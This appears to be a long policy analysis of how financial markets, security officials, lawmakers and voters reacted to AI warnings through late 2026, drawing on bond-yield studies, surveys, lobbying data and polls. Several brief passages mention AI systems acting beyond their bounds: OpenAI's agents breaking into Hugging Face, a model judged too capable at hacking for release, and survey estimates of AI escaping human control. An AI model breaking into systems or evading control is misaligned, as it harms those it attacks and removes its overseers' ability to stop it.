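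The economist Robin Brooks thinks government deficits are keeping long-term yields high. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) pointed out that AI shares fell sharply in the first week of November while long-term yields barely moved. If the AI boom had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen too. However, three weeks earlier, when investors had also begun to expect less spending on AI, the ten-year yield was heading for its largest one-day fall since 2024. The two episodes support opposite conclusions, and many other things move bond prices in any given week.

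### Bond yields when new models appear

A more systematic way to isolate AI's effect is to look at many pieces of AI news together. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. Their first version covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30 between November 2022 and December 2025, with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

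The researchers added up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, then repeated this with a window of 15 days on each side. To check whether chance could explain the results, they ran the same calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years.

Bond yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Much of the movement came before the release, possibly because some outsiders test models early and traders may have known about them. After a correction for the number of bonds examined, random dates produced a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one.

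Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Almost all of the fall in yields came around those 17 releases. Random dates matched that result less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one.

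This is fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they react in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predict. Taken literally, the simplest economic model implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange for investors to become gloomier about growth every time AI did better than forecasters expected, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider the model's assumptions implausible.

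Several economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields:

- Caleb Maresca argues that AI may enrich people who own shares while leaving those who rely on wages and safe bonds worse off. In his model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the real rate on safe debt falls to near zero.
- Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains go to wealthy households, who save much of them and so increase the demand for bonds.
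- Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, questions the gloomy reading too. They suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default did not move clearly around the releases, which counts against this.

If Maresca's model is right, low interest rates are not evidence against short timelines, which undermines the interest-rate test as a whole. Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of wealthy investors and that growth of 30% a year could hardly leave everyone else behind. Theory does not settle the matter, because in Maresca's own earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, which pushes rates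 up.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of models that the public could not download, but rose around the release of models that anyone could. This would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely.

This evidence has weaknesses. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so the windows overlap for much of that year. Share prices, including those of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is odd if the releases brought important news about AI. The ten-year real yield was slightly higher in November 2025 than at the end of 2022, so other forces more than offset any fall the releases caused.

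Investors can also be wrong. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization had declared COVID-19 an international emergency, and then fell by about a third in five weeks. Traders had the same public information as epidemiologists and a strong incentive to use it. An official who was reassured by the stock market that February would have lost time to prepare.

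### Why high share prices do not imply belief in AGI

Inflation-linked bonds are a better measure of what investors think about AGI than AI companies' share prices, which get far more attention. Higher expected profits raise share prices, but the higher interest rates that should accompany very fast growth lower the present value of those profits. Fear of extinction would also lower share prices. Chow and colleagues therefore consider the overall effect of transformative AI on share prices ambiguous.

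Tom's Hardware reported that, as of spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The figures are fairly reliable because they come from the companies' guidance to investors, but they include spending on warehouses and ordinary computing as well as AI.

Valuations of private companies are less reliable. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The $1.4 trillion was OpenAI's target, and the report came before AI shares fell in the autumn. At about the same time, Axios cited unnamed sources who put the company's annual revenue at close to $70 billion, which means investors would be paying about 20 times revenue.

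Ordinary profits could justify spending and valuations this large. If the equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10% return, $725 billion of spending has to earn about $166 billion a year after running costs. Spending that much every year would eventually require earnings of about $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of the world's economic output. AI would have to become one of the most profitable industries in history, but it would not have to replace most workers or make the economy grow by 30% a year. OpenAI could be worth $1.4 trillion if it eventually earned about $70 billion a year, less than the $100 billion Alphabet earned in 2024.

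Companies may also spend because they fear being left behind. A search company that thinks AGI is unlikely could still build data centres to stop a rival's chatbot from taking its customers, and its spending would look the same as that of a company expecting superintelligence.

Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that technology companies' investment, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth for the whole economy, though with great uncertainty. This conclusion is about the expectations of the companies building the data centres, whose leaders often made the forecasts that officials are trying to check.

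### How the boom constrains governments

Politicians can worry about what investors will do without knowing what they believe about AGI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Barack Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Even so, if a president slowed data centre construction, the loss would appear in the next economic figures, while the gains elsewhere would take longer to appear.

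Voters' savings are also exposed to a fall in AI stocks. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies with large stakes in AI made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If those companies lost 40% of their value and nothing else changed, a pension fund with 60% of its money in the index would lose about 8%. Gita Gopinath, formerly second in command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a market fall on the scale of the dotcom crash would destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth.

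Investors already react to the possibility of regulation. Brooks wrote that the sell-off in the week of the November 2026 midterm elections came as investors worried about tighter rules and permits for data centres. A legislator considering an AI bill could reasonably expect it to be followed by headlines about falling share prices.

Donald Trump has changed course under pressure from falling markets before. In April 2025, shares and government bonds fell after he announced new tariffs, and a week after the announcement he suspended most of them for 90 days. Government debt may give him another reason to protect the AI industry. The United States spends more than $1 trillion a year on interest, and faster growth from AI is one of the few painless ways to make the debt manageable. If Lustig, Kung and Paron are right that investors in government debt are counting on that growth, restraining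 AI could raise the government's borrowing costs.

The political pressure created by investors' stakes has limits. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares, so many voters would lose little directly if AI stocks fell. Some measures would also cost investors far less than others. A temporary halt to training new models would threaten the profits on which current valuations depend, whereas requiring companies to admit outside auditors or protect their models from theft would cost a tiny fraction of what they spend on data centres. Shareholders might even gain from a rule that prevented an accident serious enough to bring about much harsher rules.

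The boom may also affect politics by changing how near people think AGI is. Few voters read technical evaluations, but many have seen that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and they may take this as a sign that AGI is near. The spending is weak evidence of that, since ordinary commercial hopes could explain it, but the impression may still help advocates of regulation get a hearing while prices keep rising.

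A crash in AI shares would be evidence about profits, but it would reveal little about whether an existing model could help someone attack a power grid. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq index, which is dominated by technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value. Investors had been wrong about which internet companies would make money and how soon, but the internet went on to change commerce and politics much as its enthusiasts had said it would. After a similar crash in AI shares, officials could easily conclude that warnings about AI had been part of the hype, as some did after GPT-5's disappointing launch.

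A crash could also give governments more time to respond, because developers need outside money to train larger models and many would have to slow down if lenders and shareholders withdrew. But interest in using that time would fade. A government facing a recession would have other priorities, and it might want to help the AI industry recover. Supporters of safety laws would probably do better to pass them during the boom, when the companies can afford to comply, than to count on the political mood after a crash.

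### AI money in the 2026 elections

Investors and companies also promoted these interests by putting money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of a new super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group favours a single national framework for AI over separate state laws, and announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend about $65 million on its own campaign in state elections.

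Supporters of stricter rules had less money, and much of it also came from the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and is led by two former congressmen, one Democratic and one Republican.

| Source of money | Amount announced by February 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised | A national framework and fewer state rules |
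| Meta's political groups | About $65 million planned | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $20 million given | Stronger AI safeguards |

These sums date from before most of the campaigning, and the totals that groups report themselves may include pledges, so they indicate the balance between the two sides but aren't final. They are small for the industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of more than $80 million an hour for 2026.

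The early results were mixed. In Illinois's Democratic primaries in March, Leading the Future supported two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. Bean won and Jackson lost. In North Carolina the same month, a group linked to Public First spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a challenge from Nida Allam. Foushee was the incumbent and other groups also spent money on the race, so it is unclear whether this group's spending decided it, even though the margin was small. Super PACs often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway, so their success rates overstate their influence.

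Campaign spending against one politician can influence others who are never attacked. In the 2024 elections the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent critic of the industry, and he lost. Leading the Future took a similar approach, and in November 2025 it named as its first target Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill in the state legislature. Its advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir, which suggests that the group did not expect voters to punish him for regulating AI. Legislators in other states could still see the political risk of sponsoring such a bill, months before anyone in New York had voted.

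## What surveys and briefings show about officials, legislators and voters

Campaign money can make legislators wary of regulating AI whatever they think of the warnings. Governments will also be slow to respond if the people in charge have not heard the warnings or do not believe them. To find out whether they have heard and believe them, researchers and campaigners have surveyed security officials, counted public statements by members of Congress, briefed parliamentarians and polled voters. Apart from the polls, these efforts mostly reached people who were already interested in AI or had agreed to a meeting, so they are better evidence of what some informed officials think than of how common those views are.

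### What security officials expect

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 invitations and that 111 people completed the survey, which had more than 70 questions. Of the respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, typically for about ten years. They include retired generals and former under secretaries.

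| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | The median best guess was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035 |
| When will such AI give way to systems that significantly surpass people in all domains? | The median was 2038, but 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
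| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| What are the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats? | 59% chose speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies |
| How should the speed of AI development be balanced against safety? | 38% wanted an even balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed |

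These officials take AGI seriously. Their median estimate is that it will arrive in about six years, under a stricter definition than most, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that this is close to the dates professional forecasters give. But few of the officials concluded that safety should take clear priority over speed, and an official who expects AGI soon can still think the right response is to build faster.

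The institute claims that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. The researchers asked how high a chance of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI, then compared each person's answer with their own estimate of the risk.

Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions, partly because 24% of respondents felt too uncertain to name an acceptable level. Of the 56, about 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 9 chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower one. Those who chose the same range might think the risk is slightly above or below their limit, so only 45% clearly judged the risk too high. The 61% figure includes these 9 people and still represents only 34 respondents. If the other 55 respondents had all answered, that figure could have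 been anywhere from 31% to 80%.

The result on loss of control was also overstated when it was reported. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Yet half of them thought the chance was one in three or less. Respondents may also have understood the phrase differently, since it covers both an AI agent that escapes from a test for a few days and one that nobody can ever shut down. Only a quarter of respondents put the chance of a mass-casualty catastrophe at 10% or more, so many must have had something milder in mind.

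The finding on speed of response bears most directly on whether governments would act in time, but the question was about defending against AI threats. Many respondents were probably thinking of how quickly agencies could react to an attack, and fewer of how quickly Congress could pass a law. In written comments, one respondent said, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years before. Some pointed out that no procedure exists for turning a sign of lost control into a decision. Respondents split evenly, at 39% each, over whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI.

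The survey has a serious sampling problem. IST recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, and 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is important. Respondents also complained that most of their colleagues underestimate the pace of AI. If they are right, the typical security official would have given later dates. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

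The survey began just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Asking the same questions again would show whether the break-in changed any minds.

### What members of Congress say in public

Politicians are harder to survey, so the best evidence about Congress comes from members' public statements. One researcher had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model released in September 2025, search the web for what every member had said about AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the statements for how seriously the member took AGI and how much the member worried about human extinction and about competition with China. About 20 of the 535 members, or 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members.

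The scores are rough. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list because he said AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, but someone who thinks AGI is impossible could say the same. Another member was included partly because he had recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023. Errors in the other direction are just as likely. Silence is poor evidence of disbelief, since a member who has read a lot about AI may have said nothing because no vote was due and no constituent had asked. The count also predates the incidents of summer 2026.

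Roughly a third of the members of Congress who took AGI seriously were worried mainly about losing a race to China. For them, as for Roosevelt in 1939, a more convincing warning could be a reason to race. Members who took AGI seriously came from across the ideological range, but those most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats.

A June 2025 hearing on AI, held by the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, was an early sign of change. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' questions would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a government that lost control of its own AI could threaten every country. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably frightened many of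 his colleagues and that "anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention".

But much of the hearing was about beating China, and in the same week Congress seemed likely to approve a long ban on state AI regulation. Transformer also noted that a similar burst of interest in Washington in the spring of 2023 had faded.

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, a House Oversight subcommittee held an informal discussion. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reproduces an account of it. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the invited experts whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, was also worried but had no faith that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Rep. Burlison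 compared one company's automated factory to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Most of Congress was absent from both meetings, and the organisers' choice of experts influenced what members heard. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, spoke at both, but the change from 2025 to 2026 is too broad for one witness to have caused it. By December, AP found that Democrats and some Republicans felt real urgency, but there was no consensus on which ideas belonged in a final bill. Many members now seem to accept that there is a problem, and their disagreements are increasingly about what to do.

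### Briefing parliamentarians one at a time

The campaign group ControlAI has tried to speed up Britain's recognition of the threat from AI by meeting legislators individually. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) described the meetings she held for the group between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third of the legislators she met were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

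She estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional chatbot use. They were also short of time and staff. An MP usually has three to five staff, many of whom spend their days on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. One aide told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assured her that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it.

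García Martínez found that when she said AI might cause human extinction, people wanted to know how. They listened more readily when she began with a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and showed them the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When parliamentarians objected that chief executives were promoting their own products, she pointed to the independent scientists and to employees who had been willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. She also brought press articles and opinion polls, and compared AI with bridges and medicines, which must pass safety checks before the public can use them.

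A busy legislator has good reason to rely on expert opinion, but a list of worried experts would be just as persuasive if they were wrong. García Martínez did not test one argument against another, so her account of what worked is a practitioner's judgement.

ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement in public. Aides and MPs had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025 one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met had supported the statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her later account, covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, including 14 attended only by staff. By then the statement had more than 100 supporters.

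Support for the statement is weaker evidence of belief than those numbers make it seem. The statement opens by reporting what scientists and chief executives have said about extinction, then claims that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely and superintelligence decades away. ControlAI now seeks a ban on superintelligence. The statement does not mention a ban, so the signatures do not show how many parliamentarians would vote for one.

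The fullest outside assessment comes from lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, though they are not independent of ControlAI. They disclose that both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat in the UK Parliament. Those 93 were split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

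They also calculated that about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. If that rate applies to roughly 160 meetings, about 78 people signed after a briefing and nearly 50 signed without one. The rate had risen from one in three a year earlier. García Martínez's pitch may have improved, but AI was also in the news more often, and signing is less risky for a politician once a hundred colleagues have signed.

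The assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 supporters was a good result. ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at a rate of 94 a year, with about three people working on Parliament. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, averaged about 45 a year. But a campaign for a referendum on European Union membership won over 87 MPs in about twelve months in 2011, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI did in sixteen. The referendum campaign had a wealthy chairman, a friendly press and an issue that voters already knew. The comparison supports the view that ControlAI did unusually well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but not that it set a record.

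García Martínez wrote that support began to spread by itself after the first 40 or 50 signatures, as parliamentarians introduced her to their colleagues. The totals do not show it accelerating. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, after about a year, and took another five months to reach 125. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the figure at more than 125 at the end of July 2026, though it may have used an old count. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed how far she had to scroll through the news to find any mention of the attack by OpenAI's agents.

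ControlAI has mostly reached people who do not run the government. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Companies have legitimate business with ministers, so the imbalance does not prove undue influence. But ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a hundred concerned backbenchers matter mainly if they can persuade the cabinet.

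The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of a control group. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the warning than those who ignore the invitation, and some would have signed without the meeting. ControlAI could have measured its effect by choosing at random which MPs to approach first, then comparing what those MPs and the rest said in Parliament over the next six months.

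### Experiments on how officials use evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, describes a similar experiment on tax collection, involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers told some mayors, chosen at random, about studies showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, an increase of about a third. In a separate experiment, mayors were willing to pay for research results, valued larger studies more and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings.

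So a short explanation of good evidence can change what a government does. But this case was easy, because the letters were cheap and brought in money, earlier trials had shown that they worked, and a mayor could order them without anyone else's consent. A legislator who hears a warning about AI gets a forecast instead of a trial result, and the remedy may be expensive and need the agreement of hundreds of others. An AI briefing is therefore likely to have a smaller effect on policy than 10 points. Even at 10 points, 160 briefings would have won ControlAI only about 16 supporters it would not otherwise have had. The true number could well be higher, though, because signing a statement takes much less effort than changing how a town collects taxes.

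Officials who take in evidence can still misjudge it. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They asked participants to predict how well an aid programme would work, showed them results and asked again. Participants changed their predictions more when the results exceeded their expectations than when they fell short. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

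If officials treat news about AI in the same way, reassuring news, such as the disappointing launch of GPT-5, will change their views more than an equally strong warning. They will also tend to overlook the uncertainty in forecasts, as von der Leyen did with Amodei's. But the participants were judging programmes that many of them wanted to succeed, and it is uncertain whether officials would be as optimistic about a danger that few of them have a stake in.

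In *Weighing the Evidence*, a related study with Sampada KC, Vivalt and Coville asked policymakers to choose between programmes meant to raise school enrolment. The policymakers would accept a programme that raised enrolment by 6.3 percentage points less if a local expert had recommended it, and most such programmes raise enrolment by less than that in total. García Martínez may therefore be right that the choice of messenger matters a great deal. A warning from a country's own scientists or testing institute could count for more than the same warning from a company in San Francisco.

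Politicians are more likely to misread evidence when it conflicts with firm views they already hold. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians simple tables of user satisfaction with two providers of a service, such as two schools, and asked which had done better. When the tables labeled one school as public and the other as private, the politicians' answers depended heavily on their ideology. Roughly 85% or more read the table correctly when the right answer suited their views, compared with between about 40% and 60% when it did not. Giving the politicians more evidence made them rely more on their prior views.

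Public versus private provision is one of the oldest arguments in politics, whereas AI was not yet a party issue when most American legislators first heard the warnings. Baekgaard's results suggest that this advantage may not last. Once a party has taken a position on AI, further test results could harden opinion on both sides, and waiting for more evidence would be the slowest way to persuade a government.

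### What voters want

American voters are easier to study than officials because pollsters can draw representative samples. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled adults across the country in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect American workers.

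Voters were already worried before the summer's incidents. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. The figure in a September poll was lower. That does not prove that concern fell, because the two polls may have used different wording, but there is no sign of a surge. The incidents seem to have affected politicians more than the public, perhaps because most of the public was already worried.

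Pollsters usually ask about each goal separately, which lets people support all of them. In the September AP-NORC poll, most adults also considered economic growth highly important, and about half said the same of technological innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults interviewed by YouGov between 16 and 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A senator who wants to limit the pace of AI development by law and a president who wants to stay ahead of China can therefore both cite this poll accurately.

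Voters also disagree about who should be in charge of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A federal law that overrode the states could disappoint many people who say they want more regulation.

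Many Americans doubt that their leaders will act on AI. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Marketplace, most voters said that President Trump and Congress do not take the risks of AI seriously. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party would do better. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to switch votes over it.

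Party differences over AI may be growing. At the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, after Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. The comparison is only suggestive because the pollsters differ, and CBS News found that same month that views on AI did not closely follow party. If the gap is real, AI is starting to become a partisan issue, like those on which the politicians in Baekgaard's study misread tables of data.

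### Electricity bills, data centres and the midterm vote

In an exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

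The exit poll asked about AI and data centres in a single question. A voter who fears that a data centre will raise their electricity bill would give the same answer as one who fears that AI will escape human control. If three-quarters of the 56% were thinking mainly of data centres, AI itself was a major factor for 14% of voters. If only a quarter were, it was a major factor for 42%. The answers also don't show which way the issue pushed people, since a builder who hopes to work on a data centre might also call it crucial.

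The ballot measures are better evidence in one respect, because voters had to make a decision with consequences. But the measures were about data centres, which people oppose because of their demand for power and water or their effect on the neighbourhood. People would have many of the same objections if the data centres weren't used for AI. Restrictions in one place may also move construction to another, and they slow AI development only if enough places adopt them to make computing power scarce or more expensive.

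Even voters who are worried about AI itself often aren't thinking of superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporter that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*. A politician could offer voters like him money for retraining, and could respond to voters angry about data centres by making the owners pay for new power lines. Both policies might be sensible and popular, but neither would do much about the dangers that Hinton and Amodei describe. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward relief more than prevention, which suggests that politicians will be drawn to such measures.

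Anger about data centres could still help people who want limits on AI itself. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a seat there. These results show that a candidate can favour strict rules for AI and be elected, which may reassure legislators who have watched the industry's political groups spend heavily. Showing that the position won votes would require comparing how such candidates did with how their party normally does in the same districts, and separating those who talked about AI from those who talked only about electricity.

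## The United States federal response, 2023 to December 2026

The Congress elected in November 2026 will take office after three and a half years of federal responses to warnings about AI, most of them from the White House. The table pairs each of the main warnings with the first substantial federal response. The pairing takes some judgement, because presidents act for several reasons and legislators had drafted some of the bills before the incidents that drew attention to them.

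| Warning | First substantial answer | Interval | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and executives publish the extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | President Biden's executive order, 30 October 2023 | 5 months | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Anthropic briefs officials on Claude Mythos, April 2026 | President Trump's review order, 2 June 2026 | About 2 months | In force, but review is voluntary and its terms are secret |
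| Amazon's chief executive reports a flaw in an Anthropic model, June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models, mid-June | Less than a month | Lifted on 30 June |
| OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | Two House bills on frontier AI, 23 July | 2 days | Not passed |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, 8 September 2026 | White House Accord, 29 September | 3 weeks | Voluntary |
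| Anthropic reports a new theoretical attack on encryption, around the end of November 2026 | Federal statement and guidance, 2 December | Days | Goal of switching to new encryption by 2031 |

### Biden's order and its reversal

The extinction statement of May 2023 was one sentence long and contained no specific request. Five months later, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to report their largest training runs and their safety test results. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any developer was known to have used.

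The federal government recognized the problem and decided how to respond fairly quickly, but it was slow to carry out its decisions. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 and had not finished it when Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI with executives and researchers in late 2023 and published a road map in May 2024. The Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on AI accountability in November 2023, but it never reached a vote in the full Senate.

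Congress can pass a law on AI when the harm has identifiable victims. The Take It Down Act requires websites to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. It was introduced in June 2024, and Trump signed it eleven months later. Hardly anyone opposed it, and it does not regulate the development of AI.

The new administration thought state regulation was a bigger problem than AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and supporters of such a ban failed again that autumn. In December Trump issued an executive order that told several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws and allowed them to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he justified the order by the need to keep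 pace with China. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

Implementation of that order also stalled, which shows that slow agencies can delay deregulation as well as regulation. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* noted in spring 2026 that two agencies had not produced the documents expected of them, so states still did not know whether they would face a legal challenge.

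### Mythos and the review order

In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos and its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Congress's technology agenda that month was mostly data privacy and a surveillance law that was about to expire, according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

The executive branch took the warning seriously almost at once. By early May the White House was drafting an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 90 days before public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024.

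On 21 May Trump postponed signing the order, saying he did not "want to do anything to get in the way" of the American lead over China. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) cites a Politico report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among those who had objected. Sixty-two conservative executives, faith leaders and others had written to support the order and ask for mandatory testing, so the dispute did not simply divide conservatives from liberals.

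Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, after a twelve-day delay that gave the industry a chance to shape the text. The order asked for up to 30 days of access before a developer released a model to "trusted partners". Those partners may get a model some time before the public does, so the government probably lost less than the 60-day difference between the two versions.

The order also required agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI and to develop classified tests for deciding which models to review. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, followed in six weeks. But by September the administration had narrowed it in practice, as Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reported.

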